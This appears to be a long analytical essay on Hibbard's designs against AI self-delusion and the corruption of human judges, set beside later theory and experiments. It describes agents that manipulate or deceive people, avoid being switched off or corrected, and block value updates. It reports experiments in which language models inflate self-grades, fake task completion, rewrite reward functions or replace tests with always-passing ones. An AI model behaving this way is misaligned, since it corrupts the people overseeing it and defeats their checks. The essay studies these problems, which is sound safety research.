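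Russell's ideas partly resemble Hibbard's. Russell suggests that a machine could learn a separate model of preferences for each of billions of people, and that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard's agents do much the same, though he prefers displays that people can explore. Both men also treat what people express as evidence of their preferences. In slides from the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017), Russell describes a reward signal as a human action that provides information, which removes the motive for wireheading.

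Russell had described learning preferences from behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998, before Hibbard proposed it. Hibbard counts his failure to cite this research as a weakness of his paper. He also calls his concave function "a hack", but doubts that anyone has a good theoretical alternative.

The two proposals differ most on uncertainty. Russell wants a machine to keep some probability, however small, on every possible set of preferences. Hibbard says his agent does this, but it keeps only the most probable program and discards the rest, so any uncertainty about what people value has to be inside that one program.

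Russell's approach also requires the machine to remain uncertain about people's preferences while it acts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he explains that a machine that can learn nothing more about those preferences might as well maximize the average over the possible ones. Uncertainty changes the machine's behavior only if it expects further evidence, and then it has a reason to let people switch it off.

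Suppose that a woman would rate a machine's plan 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4, and that she would rate switching the machine off at 0.5. Leaving f aside, going ahead is worth 0.58 on average. Russell's machine does better to let her decide. If she knows her own mind, she stops the plan only when it is bad, so waiting for her is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Hibbard's acting agent calculates the average of 0.58 from what it knew when it learned the model, and applies this figure to every later history. It can predict that the woman will reach for the switch 40% of the time, but doesn't treat this as evidence about the plan. By its calculation, letting her decide is worth

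0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.548

This is less than 0.58, so the agent goes ahead without her. It relearns people's values from time to time but doesn't account for this when it plans. It would still defer if the modeled people disliked being overruled and rated such futures low enough. In Russell's design, the machine defers because it may be wrong about what people want, whereas Hibbard's agent defers only if they want it to.

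## How was the agent to be kept from changing the people who judge it?

In 2012 Hibbard proposed that the agent consult only models of people as they were when it began to act. The agent would then gain nothing by altering people later, but it would keep serving their original values even after humanity's values had changed. In January 2015 he let the judges change along with humanity and added a rule against making them easier to please. If people rate the same events more highly after an action than people did before it, the action can receive the lowest possible value.

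### Hutter's warning

Hibbard credits Hutter with identifying the problem. Hutter had warned that machines might manipulate or threaten their human teachers, and he repeated the warning in his 2005 book. He called this "a general sociological problem" that successful AI will cause, rather than a flaw of AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO, and suggests that whether it would listen to and trust a teacher probably depends on its upbringing. That may be true of a young robot, but Hutter's warning concerns one that has become more intelligent than its teachers.

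Hibbard calls the problem reward generator corruption, which means altering the source of reward, especially the people whose judgements supply it. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, an agent that corrupts its judges can observe the world accurately, because the people really do give it high marks. Hibbard's book describes a machine that earns rewards for helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the rewards keep coming whether it helps him or not. Computing utility from an accurate model of the world wouldn't prevent this, since the model would correctly show a satisfied man.

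In the same passage Hibbard quotes his 2001 proposal to reward machines for happy faces, voices and body language, and admits that it is open to this kind of corruption, since the machine might alter people so that they express more happiness. He cites Hutter and Dewey for the problem, although Yudkowsky had made the same point against him in 2008.

### Judges from before the agent acted

The simplest way to use modeled people is to ask each of them, in the future the agent is considering, how they like their life there. Hibbard writes the answer as

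u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))

Here d is a person, z′ is the future history of the modeled world, h_d(z′) is what d experiences in it, and u_d(z′) stands for d's values by then. Because z′ appears twice, the agent can raise this number either by improving d's life or by changing d's values. Hibbard's correction replaces one of the two:

u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′))

Now z₀ is the history up to the moment the agent starts to act. The agent runs two copies of its model, one at z₀ and one at z′, and connects them so that the person in the earlier copy can observe the later one.

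Suppose the people of a town rate their lives at 0.5. The agent could improve the town, which would raise the rating to 0.7, or perform a brain operation that makes everyone love the town as it is, which would raise it to 1. If the agent goes by the ratings people would give after it acts, it chooses the operation. If it goes by how people judge those outcomes before it acts, it improves the town, because they might rate an unimproved town full of neighbors with altered brains at only 0.1.

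The fixed list of judges removes a similar motive to create people. If the town has 100 people who each score 0.5 and the agent could create 900 more who are perfectly content, counting them would raise the average score to 0.95. With a fixed list, only the scores of the original 100 count. Hibbard's 2008 social contract had no such protection.

Both measures remove the agent's motive to alter people to raise the ratings they give, but it may still have other reasons to manipulate them. If the original judges would love a new power plant and the town's present residents oppose it, the agent could gain by deceiving the residents. It would refrain only if the judges noticed the deception on their short visit to the future and disliked it enough to rate that future lower.

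### When the judges are out of date

If the judges and their values are fixed, the agent serves living people less well as time passes. Hibbard asked whether anyone would want the present world run according to the "prejudices of past centuries". An agent that started in 1800 would still be consulting people who accepted slavery and ignoring everyone born since. He expected people to become richer, more intelligent and better educated by their own choice, and thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems then ran the world to serve their old values.

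In the prize-winning paper of 2012, Hibbard suggested that the agent periodically redefine its utility function, but noted that this could be risky. In the book he called outdated values the bigger risk and concluded that the agent must make these updates. He proposed that the current members of the list of judges decide by consensus who else is human, so that new kinds of beings could join. This revives the method of his 2004 design, in which the people a machine already recognized helped it recognize others. It also partly restores a risk of corruption that the fixed list had removed, because an agent could try to persuade the current members to admit a billion contented newcomers.

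### Why updating creates a conflict

An agent that knows its values will change may have reasons to interfere with the change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that considers baking cakes and killing people equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it asks, it will do what they say.

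Suppose the agent judges everything by its present, evenly divided values. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it expects each answer half the time, so asking is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

If the agent doesn't ask, it kills three people and gets 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, because it expects its later self to act on values it doesn't fully share.

The agent could instead judge each outcome by the values it would hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can foresee that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it again prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would prefer that answer and might try to get the programmers to give it. Armstrong lists ways of doing this, including leading questions, asking when people are tired, bribes and threats.

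Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a simpler case of the same conflict. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which make him a believer. He rates seeing them at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. If his opinion at each moment counts, three rounds are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. If only his initial opinion counts, the system leaves him alone. But under that same rule, if Bob starts as a believer, the system shows him conspiracy theories forever and never lets him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and Hibbard's fixed judges have the same effect.

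Hibbard described Armstrong's problem as one case of an inconsistency between an agent's definition and its utility function. The definition includes steps the designers built in, such as updating the list of judges, while the utility function determines which actions the agent chooses. The agent therefore has a reason to remove any built-in step that lowers its expected utility. Proposition 4 doesn't help, because an agent that preserves its goals would try to stop the updates.

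Armstrong's remedy requires that no action change, on average, what the agent expects the right values to be, whatever else it learns. He also describes an "indifferent" agent, which pursues its old goal until that goal is changed, then pursues the new one, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Hibbard looked for an agent that would learn how its values are updated as part of learning how they work.

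### The self-modeling agent

Hibbard had designed this agent to address a different problem, which is that real machines have only enough computing power to approximate the equations that define them. They would do better with more hardware, but a machine can't use its current hardware to work out what it would calculate with more, at least not in time to act. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard therefore had the agent learn from experience how valuable its actions turn out to be.

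The earlier agents compute the value of an action by looking ahead through all its possible consequences. The self-modeling agent looks back. At step t, it gives each past action aᵢ the value

ovₜ(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γu(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i)u(hₜ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The top line adds up the discounted utility since the action. The bottom line scales this sum up to what an endless future of the same quality would give, so that the agent can compare recent actions with old ones. If utility has been 0.6 at each of three steps and γ is 0.9, the value is

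(0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486) / 0.271 = 6

which is also what 0.6 at every step forever would be worth. The scaling has a drawback. One step after an action, the agent treats the first result as permanent, so a brief pleasure looks like a lasting one until more of the history has accumulated.

The agent adds these values to its record of what it has observed, and then learns the program that best explains the whole record. This program predicts values as well as observations, which is why Hibbard calls the agent "self-modeling". For each possible next action, it gives a probability for each value r that the action could turn out to have. The agent calculates the average,

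v(ha) = Σ r × P(value = r | h, a)

and chooses the action with the highest one. It plans no further than this, because the predicted value already covers the long-term results.

Hibbard gives the example of chess, where researchers have measured how a program's rating rises with the number of moves it searches ahead, so they can predict how well an improved program will play before anybody builds it. Benja Fallenstein made the same point about hardware in a summary that Hibbard (2015) quoted in a February email. If an agent's average score has risen every time it bought more computers, even a model far too small to simulate the world can predict that buying more will raise the score again.

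The agent derives its utility function from its model of the world. This is circular, because the model includes values that depend on utility. Hibbard broke the circle by computing utility from a model the agent had learned at an earlier step. The 2014 paper contains nothing about protecting the people who judge the agent. An agent that learns which actions lead to high values could learn that changing people is one of them.

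### Which people should judge an action?

In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), Hibbard combined the learning agent with human judges. He described the same construction in more detail in his book. Let pv(i, k) be the value of the action at step i when people as they are at step k rate everything that has happened since that action. Hibbard saw a dilemma in choosing k.

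One choice is k = i − 1, so that people from just before each action judge it. The judges then change as humanity does, and the agent learns how human values develop. Hibbard wrote that this also gives the agent an incentive to modify humans. His equation makes that incentive weaker than it sounds, because people who haven't yet changed judge all the results of the action that changes them. They would condemn brain surgery, as the judges of 2012 would. But each action has new judges, so the agent could change people gradually, with each step acceptable to the people the previous step had produced. An approximate learner might also learn that high values tend to follow such changes and attribute those values to the changes.

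The alternative is to use a single date for all the actions the agent is learning from, and move that date forward as time passes. All the judges behind any one decision then hold the same values, so the agent can't learn that it gains by altering people. But it learns values as if its judges would never change, even though they are replaced each time the date moves. It could conclude that it would satisfy its current judges better by stopping the replacement.

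Hibbard had each action judged by people as they were just before it, and added a test for corruption. He explained in his email that the agent then learns a function that assigns a value to a proposed action, given the agent's history. He added that this function can include how the agent's own model and utility function evolve. Updating its judges is therefore part of what the agent learns.

This doesn't fully remove the conflict. If the agent could stop the updates, people from just before that action would judge the results, and they might well prefer that the agent serve their values rather than their grandchildren's. An accurate model would then predict a high value for stopping. Hibbard proposed excluding any action that directly modifies the agent's program, but he conceded that no simple filter could catch indirect ways of modifying it, such as building another machine to do it.

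### The test for corruption

The test compares how two groups of people rate the same history:

δ(n) = pv(i, n) − pv(i, i − 1)

The later group is people as they are at step n, after the action, and the earlier group is people as they were just before it. Both rate the same events, with the same discounting and the same model of the world, so δ measures only how the judges have changed. If δ is positive, people have become easier to please, at least with what actually happened. In the town example, the operation raises the rating from 0.1 to 1, so δ is 0.9.

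Time passes after an action, so the agent has a δ for every step n from i to the present. Hibbard offered three conditions, and the designers must choose one:

- **Condition 1:** δ is never above 0.
- **Condition 2:** the sum of all the δ's is at most 0.
- **Condition 3:** the sum is at most 0 when the first δ counts once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on.

An action keeps the value that the earlier people give it if it meets the chosen condition, and otherwise gets 0. The agent also gives 0 to everything it did before it had an accurate model of the world.

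The table shows two cases with three steps each. In one, people like a change at first but soon tire of it. In the other, they resent a change and then come to like it.

| δ after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.05, −0.1 | fails, since 0.1 is above 0 | passes, with a sum of −0.05 | passes, with 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| −0.2, 0, 0.1 | fails, since 0.1 is above 0 | passes, with a sum of −0.1 | fails, with −0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.1 |

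Any action that passes Condition 1 also passes the other two. The second case shows a weakness of Condition 2, which lets early resentment offset later contentment. A manipulator who expects to win people over slowly would pass for a while, even though the people end up easier to please than they were. The action fails Condition 3, which gives the latest changes the most weight, but not immediately. After two steps, it would have passed all three conditions.

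Hibbard describes Condition 3 as requiring a downward slope in a regression line, the straight line that best fits the δ's. This is correct only if the line has to start at the origin. Its slope is then the weighted sum divided by 1² + 2² + 3² = 14, which is about −0.02 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. An ordinary regression line, which can start anywhere, would give different results. For δ's of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it slopes downward by 0.1 per step, but the line through the origin slopes upward by about 0.07, so the action fails. That is the better result, because people remained easier to please throughout. Starting at the origin also makes sense because comparing the people from just before the action with themselves gives a δ of zero.

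### Education and persuasion

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any later requests for fast food. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and is truly content, which would horrify the Alice who asked for help. Hibbard's test handles this case well. It gives the soothing a value of 0 because the later Alice rates the same meals more highly than the earlier Alice did.

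In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot helps him out of them, he may later be grateful for the therapy. His δ is positive for the same reason as Alice's, so the therapy also gets 0. The test measures only whether a person has come to approve of something, which happens in both good therapy and manipulation. They point out that the same mathematical case can make an influence look desirable or sinister, depending on the story told about it. The formal structure alone may therefore not determine which behavior is right.

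Education raises the problem on a larger scale. Hibbard wrote that education and the reduction of poverty had greatly changed human values, and he expected advanced AI to bring more of both. He hoped that people would then agree more about the common good and distinguish more sharply between desirable and undesirable outcomes. But if the agent brings about desirable outcomes, people who make this distinction more sharply will rate them higher than their less educated predecessors did. This makes δ positive, so the test gives the value 0 to the improvement Hibbard hoped for, while education passes if it makes people more critical of the world the agent has built.

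δ also counts honest persuasion as corruption. Suppose a town rates a planned tram line at 0.4 because people expect noise. After the agent builds it, they find it quiet and rate the same events at 0.7. Their values may not have changed, but they now know more about trams. Since δ can't distinguish a change of values from a change of knowledge, it counts this discovery as corruption, just as it would count a campaign of lies with the same effect on the ratings.

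The rule also gives the agent a reason to avoid anything people come to like more with time. Many new arrangements are like this, and a useful machine would introduce some of them. Hibbard could reply that preventing brain surgery is worth missing a few tram lines. That is reasonable for trams, but the losses could also include schooling and mental health treatment, which are a large part of what people might want from such a machine.

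### Making people harder to please

All three conditions allow changes that lower people's ratings. An agent could spread envy through a town until people disliked houses they had liked the year before, and every δ would be negative. It ordinarily wouldn't do this, because people as they were before the change would see the later misery and rate it low. But it could use dissatisfaction to hide other changes. An action that makes people easier to please by 0.1 at every step fails all three conditions. If the action also upset them enough to lower the first δ to −0.3, the sequence would be −0.3, 0.1, 0.1. This passes Condition 2, because the sum is −0.1, but still fails Condition 3.

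A more serious difficulty is that δ measures every change in people since the action, whatever caused it. Hibbard attributes the difference to the action, but the equations don't compare it with what would have happened otherwise. If a good harvest or a new religion made everyone more content by 0.05, every action just before it would have a δ of about 0.05 and get the value 0. Only actions that made people harder to please by at least 0.05 would pass. When contentment was rising, the rule would therefore favor actions that spread dissatisfaction. A fair test would need to estimate how people would have changed if the agent had done nothing.

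Condition 1 can also fail by chance. This could happen if people's ratings drift slightly up or down at random. If each of 20 δ's has an independent even chance of being above 0, the probability that none is above 0 is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so nearly everything the agent had ever done would get the value 0. The other two conditions are less likely to fail this way because random changes tend to cancel out.

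Deaths have the opposite effect. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, because removing them would be another built-in step that conflicts with maximizing utility. Suppose everyone rates a history at 0.6, and over some years a tenth of the people on the list die of natural causes. The average drops to 0.54, although the survivors' ratings haven't changed. Under a plain average, an agent could then make the survivors easier to please, raising their ratings to about 0.67, before the average exceeded 0.6 and δ turned positive.

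The penalty for failing the test is a value of 0, the lowest possible, but Hibbard expected sane people to give human extinction *nearly* the lowest. If they rated extinction at 0.01, the agent would prefer it to a school that fails the test. This would matter only if every harmless option also failed, which could happen in a period of rising contentment.

### Confidence instead of proof

The test applies only to actions the agent has already taken. The agent will avoid corrupting people in the future only if its model learns from past actions that got 0 to expect 0 for similar new ones. Hibbard acknowledged that this depends on how accurately the model generalizes. He proposed a training period in which designers force the agent to take various actions, such as improving its hardware or protecting itself, so that it learns their effects. He didn't include altering people among these actions,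 and an agent that had never altered anybody would have no example of the penalty to learn from. To provide one, the designers would need either victims or a very good simulation.

Hibbard's proof covers only an idealized agent, and a real agent breaks its assumptions. In the book he builds the test into an ordinary utility function, which is 0 whenever any past action fails the chosen condition. By Proposition 4, the idealized agent would keep this utility function. But it would be paralyzed as long as any past action failed the condition, because every possible future would have a utility of 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another.

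He therefore concluded that it was "hard to imagine a proof" that the learned model would prevent the corruption of human values, but that it might be possible to estimate the probability that it would. Peter Sunehag and Hutter had argued that statistical learning is far more efficient than precise logical reasoning, so Hibbard expected practical AI systems to rely on it. Their safety might then have to rest on statistical confidence too. Designers could estimate the errors in the agent's model and in the utility computed from it, and let the agent act only once these were small enough. His full proposal had eight components, and he wrote that something so complex was likely to contain errors.

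Giving up on absolute proof is sensible for a machine that learns about a world nobody fully understands. But the efficiency of statistical learning is a reason to expect engineers to use it, and is little evidence that they can make it safe. If an agent corrupts nobody in n independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so they would need some three million trials without a failure to show a rate below one in a million. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the agent will face, but an agent that adds to its own resources keeps entering new situations, where it can influence people in ways that none of the trials included.

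## Have later theory and experiments supported these designs?

Later theory supports Hibbard's argument about self-delusion, under conditions he didn't fully state. Experiments provide much less evidence, because nobody has built any of his agents. The available experiments use language models trained with rewards.

### Learning a utility function from rewards

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept Hibbard's argument that an agent has no reason to falsify its reward if it values states of the world. Their practical objection is that designers must write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which is hard if they can't read that representation or if the goal is as vague as making people happy. Rewards are much easier to give, so Everitt and Hutter's agent receives rewards but treats them as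 evidence about the true utility function.

In their model, a judge looks at the world's state s and gives it the reward u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. The agent receives d(u\*(s)), where d serves as Ring and Orseau's delusion box and leaves the reward unchanged unless the agent tampers with it. The agent doesn't know u\*, so it starts with a probability C(u) for each candidate u.

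Learning from rewards doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a chess program can either keep the game level or lose it, and has two candidate utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Level game | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

An unrestricted agent would lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. Only u₂ gives a lost game the value 1, so the agent would conclude that u₂ was right and that losing was good. It would expect a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from a draw. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward-maximizer does.

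Their remedy is to restrict what the agent may do. For each state that an action could produce, the agent makes two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that it will receive the reward r, with any tampering included. C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give the state s the value r. The agent may take the action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that could result. In a lost game with an honest sensor, both predictions give −1 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3, so the rule permits losing. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1, B gives the reward 1 a probability of 1, while C still gives it 1/3. The rule forbids this.

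Under the rule, the agent can't plan to shift its own beliefs about what is good, which is close to the condition Armstrong proposed. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. The value of a permitted action simplifies to

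V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over all s and u

The formula no longer includes the reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and a tied game is worth 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

They also tried the rule on a toy problem with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. The reward-maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out the probabilities C(u) from two states that were certain to be free of tampering. Under most settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states without tampering.

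This improves on Hibbard's 2012 journal paper because designers don't have to write a specification and match it to the agent's model. They still have to supply the candidates, and a bad one can bring the problem back. For example, a utility function that values the displayed reward fits whatever the sensor shows, so no evidence can count against it. An agent that gives it enough weight has a direct reason to tamper. Everitt and Hutter prove that this reason disappears if every candidate depends only on the world apart from the tampering. This is their formal version of Hibbard's argument. Hibbard told them privately that his model-based utility functions were different in spirit, but they think a similar argument covers both.

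The theorem is also limited to one action followed by one reward. In a tied game, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so the rule lets the agent fix its sensor at 0. This is harmless if nothing happens afterwards, but if the agent has more games to play, its sensor can no longer tell it how they go. Everitt and Hutter expect the agent not to fix its sensor, since it gains nothing from it.

The rule could also protect the judge from surgery that made him reward every state with a 1, because the two predictions would then differ, as they do for the stuck sensor. But this works only if the designers count his new opinion as a distorted reward rather than as his new values. Otherwise, they face Hibbard's problem of deciding which changes in people to respect.

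More recent work has continued to move away from reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and proves that optimal policies still exist. This result gives agents like Hibbard's a firmer mathematical basis, but it doesn't show which utility function designers should choose.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

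*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, distinguishes between an agent tampering with the reward function, which is the program that turns information into a reward, and tampering with the information that program receives.

The paper illustrates both with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the reward function wrongly favors rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds. A reward-maximizer makes both valuable and collects them all. In the other version, the agent sees only four squares and can add false diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward-maximizer fills its view with false diamonds and walks to the goal area.

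Hibbard's model-based utility function is a remedy for the false diamonds. The agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any false ones, and it can clear its view again later, so a good model keeps track of where the real ones are. The paper calls his idea creative but says he showed only that it works in specific cases.

The paper uses causal diagrams to get a more general result. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of causes leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Suppose the agent plans as though its present model will always be in use, its reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The diagram then contains no such chain through future models, so the agent has no motive to tamper with them. Its beliefs therefore keep a stable meaning, and a correct reward function can continue to use them.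 This is the best theoretical support for Hibbard's proposal so far, although someone still has to supply the correct reward function.

His other remedy, querying models of people as they were before the agent acted, addresses tampering with the reward function. If people's feedback trains that function, an agent can change the function by changing the people. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that restates the classification, calls this feedback tampering. The table matches the later terms to Hibbard's.

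| Later term | What the agent changes | Hibbard's closest term | His remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tampering | the information that the reward function receives | self-delusion | utility computed from a learned model |
| Feedback tampering | the people or data that train the reward function | reward generator corruption | ratings by models of people from before the agent acted |
| Rewriting the reward function | the program that calculates the reward | changing the utility function | judging the change by the present utility function |
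| Gaming | nothing in the reward process; it exploits a badly chosen reward | none | learning values from people |

Hibbard's three remedies for tampering all make the agent judge the future by the present version of something it could otherwise change. The drawback is that the agent's aims change whenever that version does. In the grid world, an agent that foresees this change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that ignores it accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds. Hibbard ran into the same problem when he wanted to update the judges.

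The paper describes another method that could have helped Hibbard. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that reward function. In Hibbard's design, the judges would be people as they would have been if the agent had left them alone. The agent would follow changes that people made by themselves, but would gain nothing by altering anyone. Hibbard's test for corruption does not compare people with how they would have been without the agent's influence.

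The method would still ignore what people learn from the agent's actions. In the tram line example, nobody would have discovered that trams are quiet if the agent had never built the line. To learn people's true values, an agent might also use unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation.

### Hibbard's place in the 2018 survey

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites only one of Hibbard's works, *Model-based Utility Functions*. It cites the paper once to support the statement that model-based agents with preprogrammed reward functions are "much less prone" to hijacking their reward signal, and once as one of several studies of why agents preserve their utility functions.

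The survey omits the two-stage architecture and the self-modeling agent. It discusses agents that influence the data used to train their reward functions, but cites Armstrong for this problem. It also reports that an agent has much less incentive to corrupt its reward data if it can check the data against several sources, which favors Hibbard's use of many judges. Checking several sources helps only while they remain independent of the agent.

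Hibbard said in 2019 that his prize-winning paper was largely forgotten, and the record supports this. Even his journal paper has been recognized mostly by Everitt and Hutter, who wrote or co-wrote the two theoretical papers and the survey.

### Reward models learned from human approval

Engineers now train language models by a method that resembles Hibbard's first proposals. People compare outputs, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe an earlier experiment that used short video clips of an agent's behavior. If people consistently prefer the clips in which the agent doesn't fall off a cliff, the reward model gives falling a low score.

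A reward model that engineers train once and don't update is like Hibbard's 2001 recognizer. According to the survey, the model's training data may not describe situations the agent reaches much later, so it is better to keep collecting judgements during use, as Hibbard also preferred in 2004. The biggest change from Hibbard's 2001 and 2004 schemes is that people give their opinion of the machine's behavior, whereas his early machines looked for signs of happiness.

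Reward models can fail much as Yudkowsky expected the recognizer to fail. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, explain that language models often learn to exploit a reward model's errors, earning high scores with incoherent or undesirable text. They also mention that some OpenAI chat models tend to flatter users. These failures are mild compared with Yudkowsky's example of a galaxy filled with smiley faces, but they show that a learned measure of approval can become unreliable when a model is trained hard to maximize it.

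The 2012 two-stage design uses approval to rate predicted futures, whereas a reward model usually scores an existing answer without predicting its effects. The acting agent in the 2012 design also uses the ratings whenever it chooses an action. In language models, the reward model is normally used only during training, when its scores guide changes to the network.

It is unclear what goals a trained language model has. *Math for AI safety* questions the natural assumption that a system trained on a reward will seek that reward once deployed. It says a theory that could predict an AI's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, experiments on language models can show what models learn from rewards, but they can't test agents whose utility function the designers have fixed by definition.

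### A model that grades its own work

The experiment closest to self-delusion lets language models set their own reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

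- **Control:** the model earned a reward for correct work and gave itself no grade.
- **Honest:** the model graded its work, but the grade didn't affect its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade was its reward.

On summaries, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Llama's accuracy in the Control condition was about 0.20. The models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Control of the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the other 0.55 occurred even when inflated grades earned no reward. Inflation was about 0.20 on the film reviews, which left less room for exaggeration. Mistral still did 75% of its arithmetic correctly while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task even as it exaggerates its score.

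Letting models grade themselves is like giving them a delusion box, and they used it as one would predict from Ring and Orseau's argument. But the experimenters gave them control over their grades, so the models didn't have to discover it or plan to use it. The models also didn't falsify any information about the outside world.

The result supports Hibbard's reason for replacing a reward the agent can set, but it doesn't test his model-based alternative. In the Honest condition, the experimenters based the reward on correct answers they already had, whereas a model-based agent would have to judge the summaries using what it had learned about the world. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, for instance to influence whether a company deploys them.

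### False tomatoes and a boat that goes nowhere

Çağatan and Zhao tested four larger language models in June 2026 on text versions of small grid worlds. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal or the reward. Each environment has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

One of these worlds closely resembles a delusion box. The agent's task is to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of only 3.41, and GPT-4.1-mini earned 10.72 and 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so the bucket did not inflate its reward, but it fell well short of the best possible hidden score of about 15.

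This is the clearest case among these experiments of the outward behavior that Hibbard called self-delusion. The scores don't show whether a model understood what the bucket did. In another grid world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an object to collect. A utility function that referred to the tomatoes themselves would remove the reason to use the bucket, but the experiment can't show whether a language model could learn such a function.

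Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on tasks other than the tomato one. In a boat race, the models were supposed to complete laps and earned rewards for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but they learned to step back and forth over one tile. The two largest, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50. Finer feedback on individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix similar failures in other grid worlds.

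The boat actually crossed the tile, so the race shows neither self-delusion nor reward generator corruption. An agent with a perfect model of the race and a utility function that counted crossings would do the same. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simpler case, in which a program checks only the last two digits of a 12-digit answer. Each digit is 1 or 2, so a random answer has a 1 in 4 chance of passing the check and a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right. Computing utility from a world model would not fix this kind of check, because the designers chose the wrong thing to reward.

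One grid world resembles Hibbard's addictive drug example. In it, an agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, but its actions then become mostly random. All four larger models did nearly as well as possible. They may simply have headed for the goal, so this is weak evidence that they would refuse a harmful change to themselves for Hibbard's reasons.

### Changing the tests or the people

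Some language models have tampered with the reward function itself. In a 2024 study described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that offered increasing opportunities to cheat. In fewer than 1% of cases, the models then rewrote their own reward functions in new tasks, although nobody had trained them to do that. Further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behavior.

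The October 2026 review calls the evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal and leaves open whether models would do this without such artificial training. Companies still face the wider problem in their own work. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, the AI company Anthropic described reducing reward hacking as increasingly hard.

Rewriting the reward function is neither self-delusion nor reward generator corruption. It also doesn't contradict Hibbard's Proposition 4, because that proposition is about agents that judge every change by their present utility function. Denison's models had learned from rewards for cheating and weren't given a utility function to preserve.

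*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gives a coding model a similar opportunity so that researchers can watch the behavior develop. During training, the model can replace the tests that score its program with statements that always pass. Engineers could more easily prevent this by not letting the model edit its tests, as the paper notes, but they have no equally simple way to stop a machine from influencing the people it talks to.

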